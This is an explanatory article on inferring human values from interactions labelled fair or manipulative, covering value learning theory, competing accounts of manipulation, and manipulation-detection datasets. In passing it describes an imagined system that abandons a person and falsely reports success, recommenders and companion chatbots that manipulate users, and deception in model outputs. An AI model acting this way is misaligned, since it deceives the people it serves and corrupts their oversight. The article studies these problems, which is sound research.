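# Learning human values from labelled examples of fair and manipulative interaction

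## Why behaviour alone does not reveal values, and what labels would add

Learning human values from labelled examples of fair and manipulative interaction is a family of proposals in artificial intelligence (AI) research. People would label records of interactions as fair and honest or as manipulative, and an AI would use these examples to infer part of what people value. No single paper founded the idea, and it has no standard algorithm. It is a branch of value learning, the attempt to get an AI to infer human values from evidence instead of specifying them directly. Manipulation here means influence on a person's beliefs, wants or choices that wrongly bypasses their judgement, though accounts differ on what makes it wrong.

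Labels would help because the same choice can follow from fair or manipulative interaction. Suppose a customer signs a contract for a burglar alarm after a sales talk. She may have decided the alarm was worth the price after the seller described it accurately, or he may have invented a run of burglaries on her street and told her the offer would end in ten minutes. A system that takes choices as a direct sign of wants will conclude in both cases that she values the alarm more than the money. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) suggests that machine-learning systems may already make this mistake, by showing people manipulative advertisements and then inferring from the purchases that people really like the products.

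Recommender systems, the programs that choose what appears in a social media feed, similarly infer users' interests mainly from clicks, likes and pauses in scrolling. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) contrasts the "revealed" preferences in such data with "considered" ones, meaning the choices people would make with adequate information, better options and enough self-control. Many users dislike the heated tone of online argument but still engage with posts that provoke outrage, so their clicks are a poor guide to the feed they would choose on reflection.

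### Value learning and labelled examples

Researchers use the word "values" loosely. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 172 papers and found that some did not define value alignment, and that the definitions in the rest were diverse and often shallow. Technical work usually replaces values with something narrower, a reward function, which gives each outcome or action a number. Designers then train or build a system to make that number large.

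Writing a good reward function by hand is hard because people leave so much unsaid. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) gives the example of a very capable system whose only goal is to cure cancer without harming the patient, which doesn't rule out stealing resources or kidnapping test subjects. Copying human behaviour avoids the need to write a goal, but the resulting system performs at best as well as people do. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the more ambitious hope of capturing what humans care about, so that a more capable system could serve those concerns better than people could themselves.

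An early formal proposal came from Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*. He objected to agents that simply maximise expected reward, because that goal does not match human goals. His alternative starts with a pool of possible utility functions. A utility function is close kin to a reward function; in Dewey's scheme it scores a whole interaction history, meaning everything the agent observes and does. The agent gives each candidate function a probability, and the probabilities depend on the history. It then picks the action *a* with the highest expected value:

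V(a) = Σₕ P(h | a) × Σᵤ P(U | h) × U(h)

The first sum runs over the possible histories *h* that could follow the action, and the second over the candidate utility functions *U*. *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates the scheme with a drone that can take a sandwich to a customer's workplace or to her home. Suppose the drone gives probability 0.7 to a function that scores 1 for delivery at work and 0 for delivery at home, and 0.3 to a function with those scores reversed. Flying to the workplace then has an expected value of 0.7, and flying to her home 0.3. If the customer sent a message that she was ill in bed, the probabilities would shift and the drone would fly to her home instead.

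The scheme depends on P(U | h), the rule that turns a history into probabilities. Dewey's agents can learn any utility function if their designers specify what counts as evidence about it. Sotala (2015), in *Desiderata for a model of human values*, called this a reasonable but very general starting point. In the burglar alarm case, the designers would have to decide how much a signature after ten minutes of pressure raises the probability that the customer values the alarm, because the formula takes that decision as an input.

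Soares considered labelled data as a source of such evidence, and compared it to the data used to train a program to recognise cats. Nobody can write a reliable formal test for a cat in a video, so people label many images as showing a cat or not, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs match the labels. The programmers then check the model on images that they kept out of training. Soares proposed teaching values in the same indirect way, using outcomes in place of images. His imagined system uses a model of the world to predict the outcome of each available action, rates those outcomes in a way that the labelled examples can change, and carries out the action whose outcome it rates highest.

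Labels can fit a rule that nobody intended. Soares retells a parable about a program that learned to tell photographs of woods with hidden tanks from photographs of empty woods. It did very well on the held-back pictures but badly on new ones, because the photographers had taken the tank pictures and the empty-woods pictures on different days, one sunny and one cloudy, and the program had learned to tell them apart by brightness. Similarly, a training set of happy people with high ratings and suffering people with low ones might lead a system to build mechanical dolls that proclaim their happiness, since nobody might think to include such dolls with a low rating. Labelled interactions have the same weakness. If every manipulative example is a sales call and every fair one is a chat between friends, a model can match all the labels by learning to recognise selling.

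Soares's remedy is a system that notices which features its data leave ambiguous and asks its operators about them. He considers this an unsolved problem and imagines a system that spends a week asking about wind patterns before it asks whether the happy-looking figures need brains.

### How opposite values produce the same behaviour

Soares also considered learning from behaviour without labels, through inverse reinforcement learning. This method infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that scores well on a given reward function. Soares thought observations alone might not be enough. He imagined an operator who asks a system to take a friend into hiding. The system abandons the friend somewhere dangerous, uses the resources it saved to make the operator's life more comfortable, and reports that the friend is safe. Because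 the operator trusts the report, she may well prefer what she sees to what she would have seen if the system had done its job.

Armstrong and Mindermann turned a related doubt into a mathematical result. They assume that the observer already knows exactly what a person would do in every situation, so further observation would add nothing. This complete pattern of behaviour is the person's policy, π. They treat the policy as produced by two hidden things: a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which represents everything that turns wants into actions, including skill, bias and error. A pair (p, R) fits the evidence if p(R) = π.

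Far too many pairs fit. For any reward function whatever, there is a planner that ignores it and produces π regardless. There is also a way to turn any fitting pair upside down. Define the negative of a planner, −p, as the planner that does with a reward function what p would do with its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

A rational agent with reward R therefore acts exactly like an anti-rational agent with reward −R, which wants the opposite and always picks the worst way to get it. The table below applies this to the customer and adds the interpretation most people would give.

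| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | She wanted every choice she made, including the alarm |
| Always takes the action with the lowest reward | The negative of the one above | She wanted none of them and always chose wrongly |
| Ignores rewards and follows a fixed pattern | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
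| Mostly sensible, but weak under pressure and false alarm | Safety, money and much else, in some proportion | She may have regretted the contract the next morning |

All four rows can predict her behaviour perfectly, in this sale and in every other.

Armstrong and Mindermann add a case in which either of two motives would make the same action rational. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house that only four tens could beat. Bob has been betting with great confidence, and she calls. If she wants money and judges by the cards, calling is right because four tens are unlikely. If she hopes to seduce Bob by letting him win, and judges by his confidence that he has the better hand, calling is also right. The two reward functions are exact opposites here. Observers could normally tell which motive she had by watching her play when she knew Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann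 reply that reading people in this way already requires large assumptions about how people work.

An AI that picks the wrong pair can do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann measure this harm as regret, which is how much less value the AI's policy achieves than the best possible policy would. Using a theorem from earlier work on corrupted rewards, they show that whatever the AI does, some reward function that fits the human's behaviour makes the AI's regret at least half of the worst regret possible.

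### Why simpler explanations do not help

In many machine learning problems, many answers fit the data, and the usual solution is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this would rule out the anti-rational customer. They used Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how complicated something is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so no pair that fits the evidence can be much simpler than the policy itself. The pairs in the first three rows of the table can be built from the policy with a few extra lines of code, so they are close to that minimum, and a preference for simplicity favours them. That preference also cannot distinguish a sensible pair from its inverted version, because the two programs differ only by two minus signs.

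The sensible pair is probably much longer, because it has to include how people go wrong and by how much. In one well-known experiment, the amount people would pay for goods varied with the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account of human planning would have to include the size of that effect and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about which behaviour is rational, and observing behaviour does not settle whose judgement to use. One person's judgement can also change with the order of the questions.

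The claims about the degenerate pairs and the minus signs have been proved, provided the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They fail in a language designed to break them. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is far from the simplest, and they support this with qualitative arguments. Even if the conjecture were false, the problem of the minus signs would remain.

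*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes the result as applying to a learner that infers the reward function and the planner together from a single stream of behaviour and prefers pairs that are jointly simple. A designer can avoid this result by fixing part of the planner in advance. Most existing methods assume that people choose nearly optimally, with some random error. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) allowed for particular biases and false beliefs, and inferred these jointly with preferences in a simple grid world. A few actions were often consistent with several sets of preferences, though the model recovered the range of explanations that human observers offered.

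Assuming a fixed planner also has drawbacks. Skalse and Abate argue that no model of human choice will ever be entirely right outside very narrow domains, and that even under most standard models, several reward functions fit the same behaviour. They also cite experiments in which wrong models led to large errors about rewards, and better models to smaller ones. So a better model can improve the inference, but the designer has to supply that model.

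Armstrong and Mindermann call such an addition a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about what counts as a person's values that observed behaviour cannot establish. They compare this to David Hume's claim that no "ought" follows from an "is" without a further premise. They do not think the task is hopeless, because people constantly judge what others want and when others have made mistakes, and often agree. The theorem also applies to people, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone.

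### Labels as a candidate assumption

Labelling interactions as fair or manipulative is one way to pass some of those shared assumptions to a machine. The machine might interpret the labels by assuming that a person's choices respond to her values and tend to serve them in fair dealings, but often fail to do so in manipulative ones. Under that assumption, a fair label on a sale is evidence against the hypotheses that the customer is anti-rational or that she wants nothing. A manipulative label is evidence against the hypothesis that she wanted everything she ever chose. Many reward functions would still fit the labelled behaviour. For example, a manipulative label only marks the signature as weak evidence of what the customer wanted, so she may still have wanted an alarm.

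No number of labels could prove the rule itself, because labelling is also behaviour. Mathematically, a person who ticks "manipulative" might be an anti-rational labeller who means "fair". The method has to assume that labellers mostly mean what they mark. Every survey already makes this assumption, and it is much smaller than a complete theory of human error.

Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a formal definition of manipulation that starts from a person's values. They say an AI overrides her reward function when it puts her in a situation where her own behaviour leads to high regret, as measured by that function. Applying this definition requires already knowing what she values, which is what labels are meant to help find. The definition also has no natural zero point, as they acknowledge, so an AI that merely fails to make someone perfectly rational counts as overriding her reward function.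 Few people would call that manipulation, and human labels could set a threshold closer to ordinary usage.

It would be simpler to ask people what they value, but *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) notes that people may not report their preferences honestly and that the wording of a question can sway the answer. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024) responds to the critique of behaviour-only inference by combining people's choices with their written reasons for them, using a language-processing model to classify the values behind the reasons. A label is also a comment on a choice, but someone other than the chooser can supply it, which matters when the chooser does not know that she was deceived. There is some reason to start with everyday cases, since Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman based their work on the assumption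 that people are expert at reading one another's preferences in simple and familiar settings.

In outline the method has four steps.

1. Collect records of interactions, such as sales talks, negotiations or conversations with a chatbot.
2. Have people label each record as fair and honest or as manipulative.
3. Train a detector on the labelled records, that is, a model that estimates how likely a new interaction is to be manipulative or dishonest.
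4. Apply the detector, either to the inference of values, by giving less weight to choices that followed manipulation, or to the training of an AI, by lowering its reward when it manipulates.

The second use in step four borrows from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common procedure in which people compare pieces of behaviour, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the AI towards behaviour that the reward model scores highly. The first use has been tried much less. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) still describes implementations of value learning as scarce. A family of proposals follows the same four-step outline but fills in the steps differently. For example, Armstrong's *Using lying to detect human values* would train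 the detector on lies about facts and then apply it to what people say about their values.

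## What separates manipulation from fair influence

A detector that has learned to recognise lies would still miss many unfair dealings, because honesty and fairness are separate qualities. Suppose a flood traps a family on a roof, and the only man with a boat offers to rescue them in exchange for their savings. He tells the truth about the boat, the water and the price, but most people would call his offer unfair. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use the word exploitation for unjustly taking advantage of someone's circumstances. Exploitation in this sense depends on what the exploiter gains, so the family can be exploited even though the rescue leaves them better off.

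Fair terms can also result from a lie. Two friends restore a piano together, do equal work and sell it. One of them plans to ask for more than half the money, but she agrees to an even split because the other falsely tells her that the buyer insists on paying them equal amounts.

A single label merges the two scales, so if labellers can only choose between "fair and honest" and "manipulative", neither option fits the flood or the piano. Some will mark the boatman as manipulative because his price outrages them, and others will mark him as fair because he told no lies. The family's choice is good evidence that they value their lives above their savings, even though the terms were unfair, while the friend's acceptance of half the money is poor evidence of what she wanted, even though the result was fair. A designer who wants to know which choices are good evidence of people's values therefore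 needs labels for honesty most, while one who wants an AI to treat people well needs labels for both honesty and fairness.

Manipulation also covers more than lying. El-Sayed and colleagues treat deception as a special case of it, since a person can play on someone's emotions without giving her a false belief. A speaker can even manipulate while saying only true things and arguing for a conclusion he has good reason to accept, if he leaves out a fact because he fears his listener would misread it. Philosophers disagree about what these cases have in common. *Online manipulation*, a survey of the debate, sorts their views by whether they focus on roughly how the influence works (process), what it leads to (outcome) or which standards it breaks (norms).

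Four cases help to compare the main accounts:

- A doctor who wants a patient to stop smoking frightens him with true statistics about lung cancer.
- An employer enrols new workers in a pension unless they opt out, and mentions this only on the last page of a long pack.
- A recommender system that a company has trained to increase viewing time gets people to watch for longer, though nobody told it to influence them.
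- Daniel and Elsa both come to love jazz. Daniel was so bored at a concert that he fell asleep, but he suspected he was missing something and spent weeks listening until he enjoyed it. Elsa joined a cult that reveres jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it.

### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) reviewed earlier definitions of manipulation and found that they vary along four axes. They did not combine the axes into their own definition, and they stressed that no consensus definition exists.

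An AI has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward during training. A causal influence diagram can help identify such incentives. It has separate nodes for the system's decisions, the facts about its environment and the quantity that training rewards. The system has an incentive to control a viewer's mood, for example, if a path runs from its decisions through the mood to the reward. A recommender that maximises the sum of its rewards over many steps has such a path, because changing a viewer now can make later rewards easier to get. Longer horizons give it more opportunity to do this, since no single recommendation can make someone addicted. An incentive doesn't prove manipulation, because the system may never learn to act on it. A language model can also pick up manipulative habits without such an incentive, by imitating text from the internet.

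Intent narrows down what counts as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if its behaviour makes sense as the product of reasoning or planning about how it affects some objective, without claiming that the system has a mind. One formal definition counts an action as intended if the agent performed it, had alternatives, and expected it to do at least as well as any of them. Applying this definition requires knowing what the agent expects and what it is trying to achieve, and researchers cannot easily determine either for many systems, including language models. A more practical test is to change the situation and see whether the system adapts in a way that maintains its influence over the person.

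Covertness is the degree to which someone is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. It matters because a person cannot consent to or resist influence she does not notice. It is hard to measure because people may be wrong about how a system works, and asking them whether it changed their behaviour may prompt them to say yes.

Harm seems the most obvious test for manipulation, but some influence that looks manipulative also does good. Carroll and colleagues discuss default settings on organ donor forms, which can greatly increase registrations because people tend to keep the default. Some would call this beneficial manipulation, while others would say it still harms people by bypassing their deliberation. The hidden pension default raises the same dispute. It is intended and covert, and it probably leaves most workers better off, so whether it counts as manipulation depends on whether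 manipulation must involve harm.

### Rational persuasion and manipulation

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation by the method used. They call an AI's output rationally persuasive if it is likely to change or reinforce someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. They call it manipulative if it is likely to do so by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage the person's ability to decide for themselves. They wrote these definitions for AI-generated text, but the distinction also applies to people.

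They also distinguish harm in the process of influence from harm in its outcome. On many accounts, manipulation always involves some harm in the process because it fails to respect the person's autonomy, though other considerations can outweigh that harm. Rational persuasion can still have a harmful outcome, as when someone follows good advice to give a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

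The doctor who frightens a patient about smoking is a difficult case for this account. El-Sayed and colleagues adopt a distinction between influence that bypasses reason, by working outside a person's awareness, and influence that counters reason, by stirring up emotions that the person is aware of but that conflict with her considered judgement. The doctor doesn't bypass the patient's reason, since the patient knows he is afraid and why. Whether the doctor counters it depends on whether the fear is proportionate to the risk. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that good reasoning takes relevant emotions into account, and fear of lung cancer is relevant to smoking. But a doctor who chose the most alarming true figure and left out how much the risk falls after quitting would be closer to manipulation.

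Many real conversations contain both fair influence and manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites scientific evidence for exercise and also shames the client about his body. They conclude that the distinction is important in theory but hard to maintain in practice. A single label for the coach's whole session would not record which parts were fair and which were manipulative, and a detector needs to learn that difference.

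### How a person's values changed

Daniel and Elsa show why changes in values need separate treatment. When someone's values change, so does the standard by which they would judge the change. Before his weeks of listening, Daniel might have seen a life full of concerts as a waste, and afterwards he might see it as a good life. A test of self-determination avoids choosing between his earlier and later standards. Under this test, whether a change is legitimate, meaning that it came about in an acceptable way, depends on how far the person directed the process and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel's change was therefore legitimate, whatever one thinks of jazz, but Elsa's was not, even if she freely chose to attend the first few meetings.

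The case of a third listener, Finley, is harder to judge. Finley had no particular opinion of jazz until a recommender showed them a long run of videos about it, and within weeks they were obsessed. They did not set out to learn to love jazz, and the company's desire for revenue influenced which videos they saw. Recommenders can also encourage compulsive viewing, which makes it harder to stop and reflect. Still, Finley kept far more control than Elsa did.

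Control and consent do not settle every case. A patient may freely take a medicine without knowing that it could change his personality. Someone might accept a million dollars to take a pill that makes him slightly more murderous, and so more willing to take the next one. Some acceptable changes may require giving up the power to stop halfway, just as it can be safer to keep going once you are partway across a rope bridge. Children are also a problem for the test, because parents and teachers shape children's values long before the children can direct the process.

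### Can a machine without intentions manipulate?

Whether the recommender counts as manipulative depends on how much intention manipulation requires. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in their decision-making. This fits a company that uses software as a tool better than it fits software that has learned a tactic nobody intended. But Carroll and colleagues cite a less demanding view, that a human manipulator needs only to have an aim and be reckless about how to achieve it. A company that trains a recommender to increase viewing time and never checks how it keeps people watching seems to meet that standard, whether or not the software itself intends anything.

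*Manipulation, injustice, and technology* focuses on the person being influenced. It distinguishes manipulated behaviour from manipulative behaviour, and defines manipulated behaviour as behaviour that an injustice explains. Technology can make injustice possible, so on this view it can manipulate people without having intentions. Because this definition brings fairness back in, the family on the roof might count as manipulated even though the boatman was honest. El-Sayed and colleagues would instead classify his conduct as exploitation, which they treat as separate from manipulation.

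The table applies three of the accounts to the cases.

| Case | Four axes | Rational persuasion or manipulation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frightening doctor | Intended but open, and probably helpful | Persuasion if the fear fits the risk, manipulation if it overwhelms his judgement | Acceptable if he can weigh the figures and refuse |
| Hidden pension default | Intended and covert, but probably helpful | Manipulation, because it relies on inertia | Weak, since most workers never decide, though they can opt out |
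| Recommender | Clear incentive and often covert, with doubtful intent and varying harm | Manipulation if it exploits biases | Mixed, as with Finley |
| Daniel | A friend's open enthusiasm, with no apparent harm | Little of either, since he mostly relied on his own listening | Legitimate |
| Elsa | Intended, partly covert and probably harmful | Manipulation, and perhaps coercion | Illegitimate |

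The accounts agree about Daniel and Elsa but disagree about the other cases. Labellers using different accounts will therefore agree on the extreme cases and disagree on those where guidance would help a detector most. They will also usually have only a record of what happened, which may not show what anyone intended.

### Tests by comparison

To avoid relying on words such as "covert" or "exploit", some researchers have looked for tests that compare what a person ends up wanting with what she would have wanted in some other situation. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, reviewed several such tests in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (May 2026).

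One comes from Max Harms, who compares the person's values with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. Let V stand for her values, π for the AI's policy and π₀ for the "null policy" of doing nothing. The designer then penalises the AI according to

D( P(V | π), P(V | π₀) ),

where P gives the probabilities of the different values she might end up with, and D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The penalty is zero if the AI's actions leave her likely values where they would have been anyway.

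Harms offered this penalty as a stopgap because he did not know how to define the difference between manipulation and good counsel. It applies to both, so it would discourage an AI from discussing the history of philosophy with someone in case she changed her mind. Byrnes objects that even plain facts can change what people want, though he later added that he may have overstated the point. By his reasoning, the doctor would be penalized for giving true statistics.

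The test can also penalise an AI for protecting someone. Suppose a cult would convert Elsa if the AI did nothing. An AI that warned her about the cult would be penalised for moving her values away from that baseline. In the extreme, an AI might score better by converting her itself. Harms suggested comparing her values over a very short time, so that the baseline is close to what she values now. This would let the AI protect her, but it would still penalise a conversation that changed her mind quickly and for good reasons.

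Researchers studying recommenders have run into similar problems. Carroll and colleagues describe proposals that treat any significant change from a person's starting state as harmful. They object that people also change without being manipulated, and that many changes, such as learning the news, are good for them. Other researchers estimate how a person's preferences would have shifted naturally, for instance without a recommender. In the pension example, there may be no neutral baseline, because the employer has to choose some default. Even a pack that didn't mention pensions would set one, since workers would be left out of the scheme.

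The other test replaces the baseline with ideal reflection. An AI gives good counsel if it moves someone towards what she would conclude with unlimited time and good conditions for thinking, and it manipulates her if it moves her away. Byrnes thinks this is worth exploring but doubts that the reflection has a definite result. A person might go mad if she thought forever, and it is unclear how many people would end up with true beliefs. He also suggests that the test may describe a different goal for AI, closer to working out all of a person's values than to defining manipulation. Using it to interpret labels would then be circular, as with Armstrong and Mindermann's definition.

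Ideal reflection also ignores how a person's values change. If Elsa would have come to love jazz after enough thought, the test would count the cult's use of drugs to make her love it as fair influence. *Legitimate Deliberation* puts more weight on the process. It proposes an alternative to ideal reflection based on legitimate reasoning, a notion meant to generalise logical validity and consistent use of probabilities to everything that marks good reasoning. This would rule out the drugs, but someone would still have to specify which ways of reasoning are legitimate.

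### Whether manipulation has a precise definition

Byrnes suspects that these failures have a common cause. He argues that people think of a person's wants as starting inside that person, with no earlier cause. When Ahmed acts freely, people trace the act to his will and stop there, but when someone manipulates him, they trace it past him to the manipulator. For example, if Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people treat the press as really Bob's act.

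Byrnes thinks this picture is false because wants have causes, including hunger, upbringing and the last conversation a person had. The better an observer can predict someone, the harder it is to say which of her choices were really her own. A very capable AI might come to see people as systems that respond predictably to whatever it does, and a rule against interfering with their free will would then give it little guidance. Byrnes adds that the word "manipulation" implies a judgement, since people tend to use it for influence they dislike and say "counsel" for influence they like.

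He also considers an AI that supplies information but does not try to steer what people end up wanting. He says this matches ordinary intuitions well, but he objects that an AI can't explain anything new and difficult without caring whether people understand it, and that what people believe affects what they want. He currently guesses that manipulation has no "True Name", or at least none useful for AI alignment. He takes the term from the researcher John Wentworth and uses it to mean a definition precise enough to hold up when an AI looks for loopholes in it.

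One commenter replied that deception, at least, needs no theory of free will. In deception, A tells B something false or misleading, B predictably forms a wrong belief, and B acts on it in a way that serves A's wants over B's own. This seems right, and it suggests that the honesty scale is easier to define than the rest of manipulation. But this account does not help with Elsa's case, because the cult could change her wants without telling her anything false. Byrnes answered that he wanted readers to take seriously the possibility that no definition of manipulation exists, though he had not meant to prove it. His reason was that manipulation is not like a sock, which obviously exists even if nobody can define it mathematically.

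In his own reply, Wentworth gives a reason to expect that a definition exists. He argues that a general problem-solver works by splitting problems into smaller ones that its parts handle. If each part could get ahead by overwriting the others' goals, the parts would keep sabotaging one another, and the whole would fail at anything complicated. So any powerful intelligence must have found a way for its parts to work together without manipulating each other. Wentworth guesses that many minds would arrive at the same natural solution, and that people may already use it without being able to describe it. He admits that the argument doesn't show what the solution is.

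Byrnes doubts that minds have such separate parts. When he needs to dry a sweater quickly to look nice that evening, he avoids a heat that would shrink it, because he still has looking nice in mind. He concludes only that an AI should keep its supervisor's wishes in mind in the same way. Another comment pointed out that people sometimes get so absorbed in a small task that they forget its purpose. Even if Wentworth is right, the parts of one mind serve a common goal, while a seller and a customer often do not, so a rule that keeps those parts from interfering with each other might not identify which sales talks are fair.

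### Learning the concept from examples

If manipulation has no precise definition, learning from labelled examples looks more attractive, as it did for Soares's cats. Byrnes considers an AI that learns people's overall sense of which interactions are good or bad, and expects anyone working on language models to find this the obvious solution. He sees it as giving up the search for a definition and relying on human judgement. He worries that the kind of AI he studies could gradually shift the judgements it learns from.

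Learning from examples does not resolve the disagreement between accounts. If one labeller judges by intent, another by harm and a third by control, the detector will learn some mixture of the three, and nobody will know in advance how it will treat a new case such as the hidden default. One cautious approach is to start in a small, familiar domain with examples that almost nobody disputes, try to list every form that manipulation could take there, and train the AI to hold back outside that domain. The detector would cover less, but its errors would be easier to trace.

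The timing of a label also matters. Byrnes notes that people should judge an interaction in advance, because someone who has been brainwashed will be happy about it afterwards. Elsa, who now loves jazz, might sincerely label the cult's methods fair.

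## How interactions get their labels

Elsa is a poor judge of the cult that changed her, so a label for her case would have to come from somewhere else. The burglar alarm sale illustrates four possible sources. Strangers could read a transcript of the sales talk and decide whether it was manipulative. The seller and the customer could each report what they thought was happening. Researchers could watch what the customer does, such as whether she pays a fee to get out of the contract. They could also stage the sale and tell the seller either to deceive her or to be honest with her.

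### Outside annotators

Most datasets of manipulation rely on strangers who read transcripts. For *MentalManip*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) collected 4,000 short dialogues from film scripts and asked seventeen students whether they contained mental manipulation, defined as using language to change or control what goes on in someone's mind for the speaker's own benefit. Three students labelled each dialogue. Those who answered yes also picked the tactics from a list of eleven, such as intimidation or playing the victim, and the weaknesses the speaker had exploited, such as low self-esteem.

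Manipulation is rare in ordinary talk, so Wang and colleagues first filtered the scripts. They searched for 175 phrases that often occur in manipulative conversations, such as "nobody cares about me", and trained a small model to find further candidates. About 70% of the dialogues in the finished dataset are labelled manipulative, a far higher share than in everyday life. The filter also favours manipulation that resembles the listed phrases, and may miss manipulation in polite, ordinary words.

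Later datasets moved closer to real speech. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) argues that films follow tropes, so it takes its dialogues from reality shows, in which several people may be involved in the same manipulation, but producers edit those shows for drama too. *CLAIM* (2025) uses courtroom dialogues labelled by four of its authors. Gao, Li and colleagues labelled 5,000 dialogues from unscripted talk in web videos for *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025). They kept Wang and colleagues' definition and used the same kind of phrase search. They accepted only annotators who matched at least 85% of the earlier labels on 100 test dialogues, so any mistakes that the first group of students shared could carry over to the second.

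The definition doesn't require anything to be wrong with the influence. An honest alarm seller also uses language to change what a customer thinks, and he benefits, so on a literal reading his pitch counts as manipulation. Annotators presumably fill the gap with their own sense of which pitches are unfair. The method is meant to capture that sense, which may differ from one annotator to the next.

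A transcript also leaves out facts that matter. The web-video dialogues average only 80 words. Someone reading the transcript of the alarm sale could see the ten-minute deadline but could not tell whether the burglaries had happened, or whether the seller believed they had. When the speaker is an AI, its written reasoning can supply some of what is missing. *DECOR* (2026) had two specialists label 600 scenarios for deception, and they could read the model's response and the reasoning it wrote beforehand. This helps only if the written reasoning reflects what produced the response.

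### How far annotators agree

Two annotators will agree on some dialogues by luck, so researchers usually report how far agreement exceeds chance. The most common statistic for this is kappa. Suppose Ana and Ben each judge the same 100 dialogues:

| | Ben: manipulative | Ben: not manipulative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: manipulative | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Ana: not manipulative | 10 | 50 | 60 |
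| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

They agree on 80 dialogues, so their observed agreement is 0.80. Each of them says "manipulative" 40% of the time. If they handed out their labels at random in those proportions, both would say "manipulative" on 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 of the dialogues and "not manipulative" on 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which gives a chance agreement of 0.52. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that they actually achieve:

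κ = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58.

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0. *What People Choose Not to Say* (2026) repeats a rule of thumb that values above 0.60 show substantial agreement and values above 0.80 almost perfect agreement. Using a version of kappa for more than two people, Wang and colleagues' students reached 0.596 on the film dialogues and Gao and colleagues' annotators reached 0.52 on the web videos. The annotators in both studies agreed about as well as Ana and Ben do. Both groups of researchers call this agreement moderate and say they expected it because judging manipulation is subjective.

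Agreement about deception can be higher. The two specialists in *DECOR* reached a kappa above 0.85 for responses about the economy, entertainment and healthcare, but only 0.55 for education. This fits the suggestion that honesty is easier to define than other aspects of manipulation, but the comparison is rough because the specialists could also read the model's thoughts.

Asking raters narrow questions can also help them agree. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined how companion chatbots respond when a user says goodbye. Two raters looked for specific tactics, such as playing on the fear of missing out or pressing the user to reply. Their agreement on each of six apps was between 0.91 and 1 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa. They found such tactics in an average of 37.4% of the responses from five of the apps and in none from the sixth.

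Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025) found the opposite pattern in *ChatbotManip*. They used language models to write conversations between a chatbot and a user, and seven people judged 553 of them. On a subset of 100, alpha was 0.61 for whether the chatbot was manipulative at all, but only 0.38 for gaslighting, 0.23 for guilt-tripping and 0.17 for negging (making someone feel bad about themselves so that they will comply).

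Part of this drop comes from how such statistics treat rare labels. Suppose Ana and Ben agree that a tactic is absent from 90 dialogues, and each also spots it in 5 dialogues where the other doesn't. They agree 90% of the time, but chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so kappa is slightly below zero. Contro and colleagues therefore also report a statistic that is less sensitive to this problem. It raises the score for negging to 0.50 but lowers gaslighting's to 0.24, so the disagreement about gaslighting seems real. They define gaslighting as making someone doubt her own judgement and so rely more on the manipulator's advice. A good adviser who points out a mistake may have the same effect, which could explain why people struggle to agree on the label.

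High agreement doesn't make labels correct, since two people who both mistake swearing for manipulation will agree perfectly. Disagreement can be informative, because some of it may reflect differing values and not mistakes, but researchers often remove the examples that people disagree on. Wang and colleagues made a second version of their dataset from the 2,915 dialogues on which all three students agreed, leaving out more than a quarter of the total. If the students had labelled the frightening doctor or the hidden pension default, they would probably have disagreed, and those cases would have been left out.

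### Asking about facts or about rules

The wording of the question changes the label too. The University of Toronto describes experiments by Balagopalan and co-authors, published as *Judging facts, judging norms*. One group of participants said whether each dog had certain features, such as being large, badly groomed or aggressive. Another group said whether each dog was fit to live in an apartment under a rule against those features. The two sets of labels should have matched, but people were more likely to report a feature than to say that a dog broke the rule.

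Models trained on the labels showed the same difference, and those trained on features predicted too many violations. The gap persisted where labellers disagreed a lot. It also persisted when the researchers told the first group more about the setting, so missing context does not seem to be the whole explanation.

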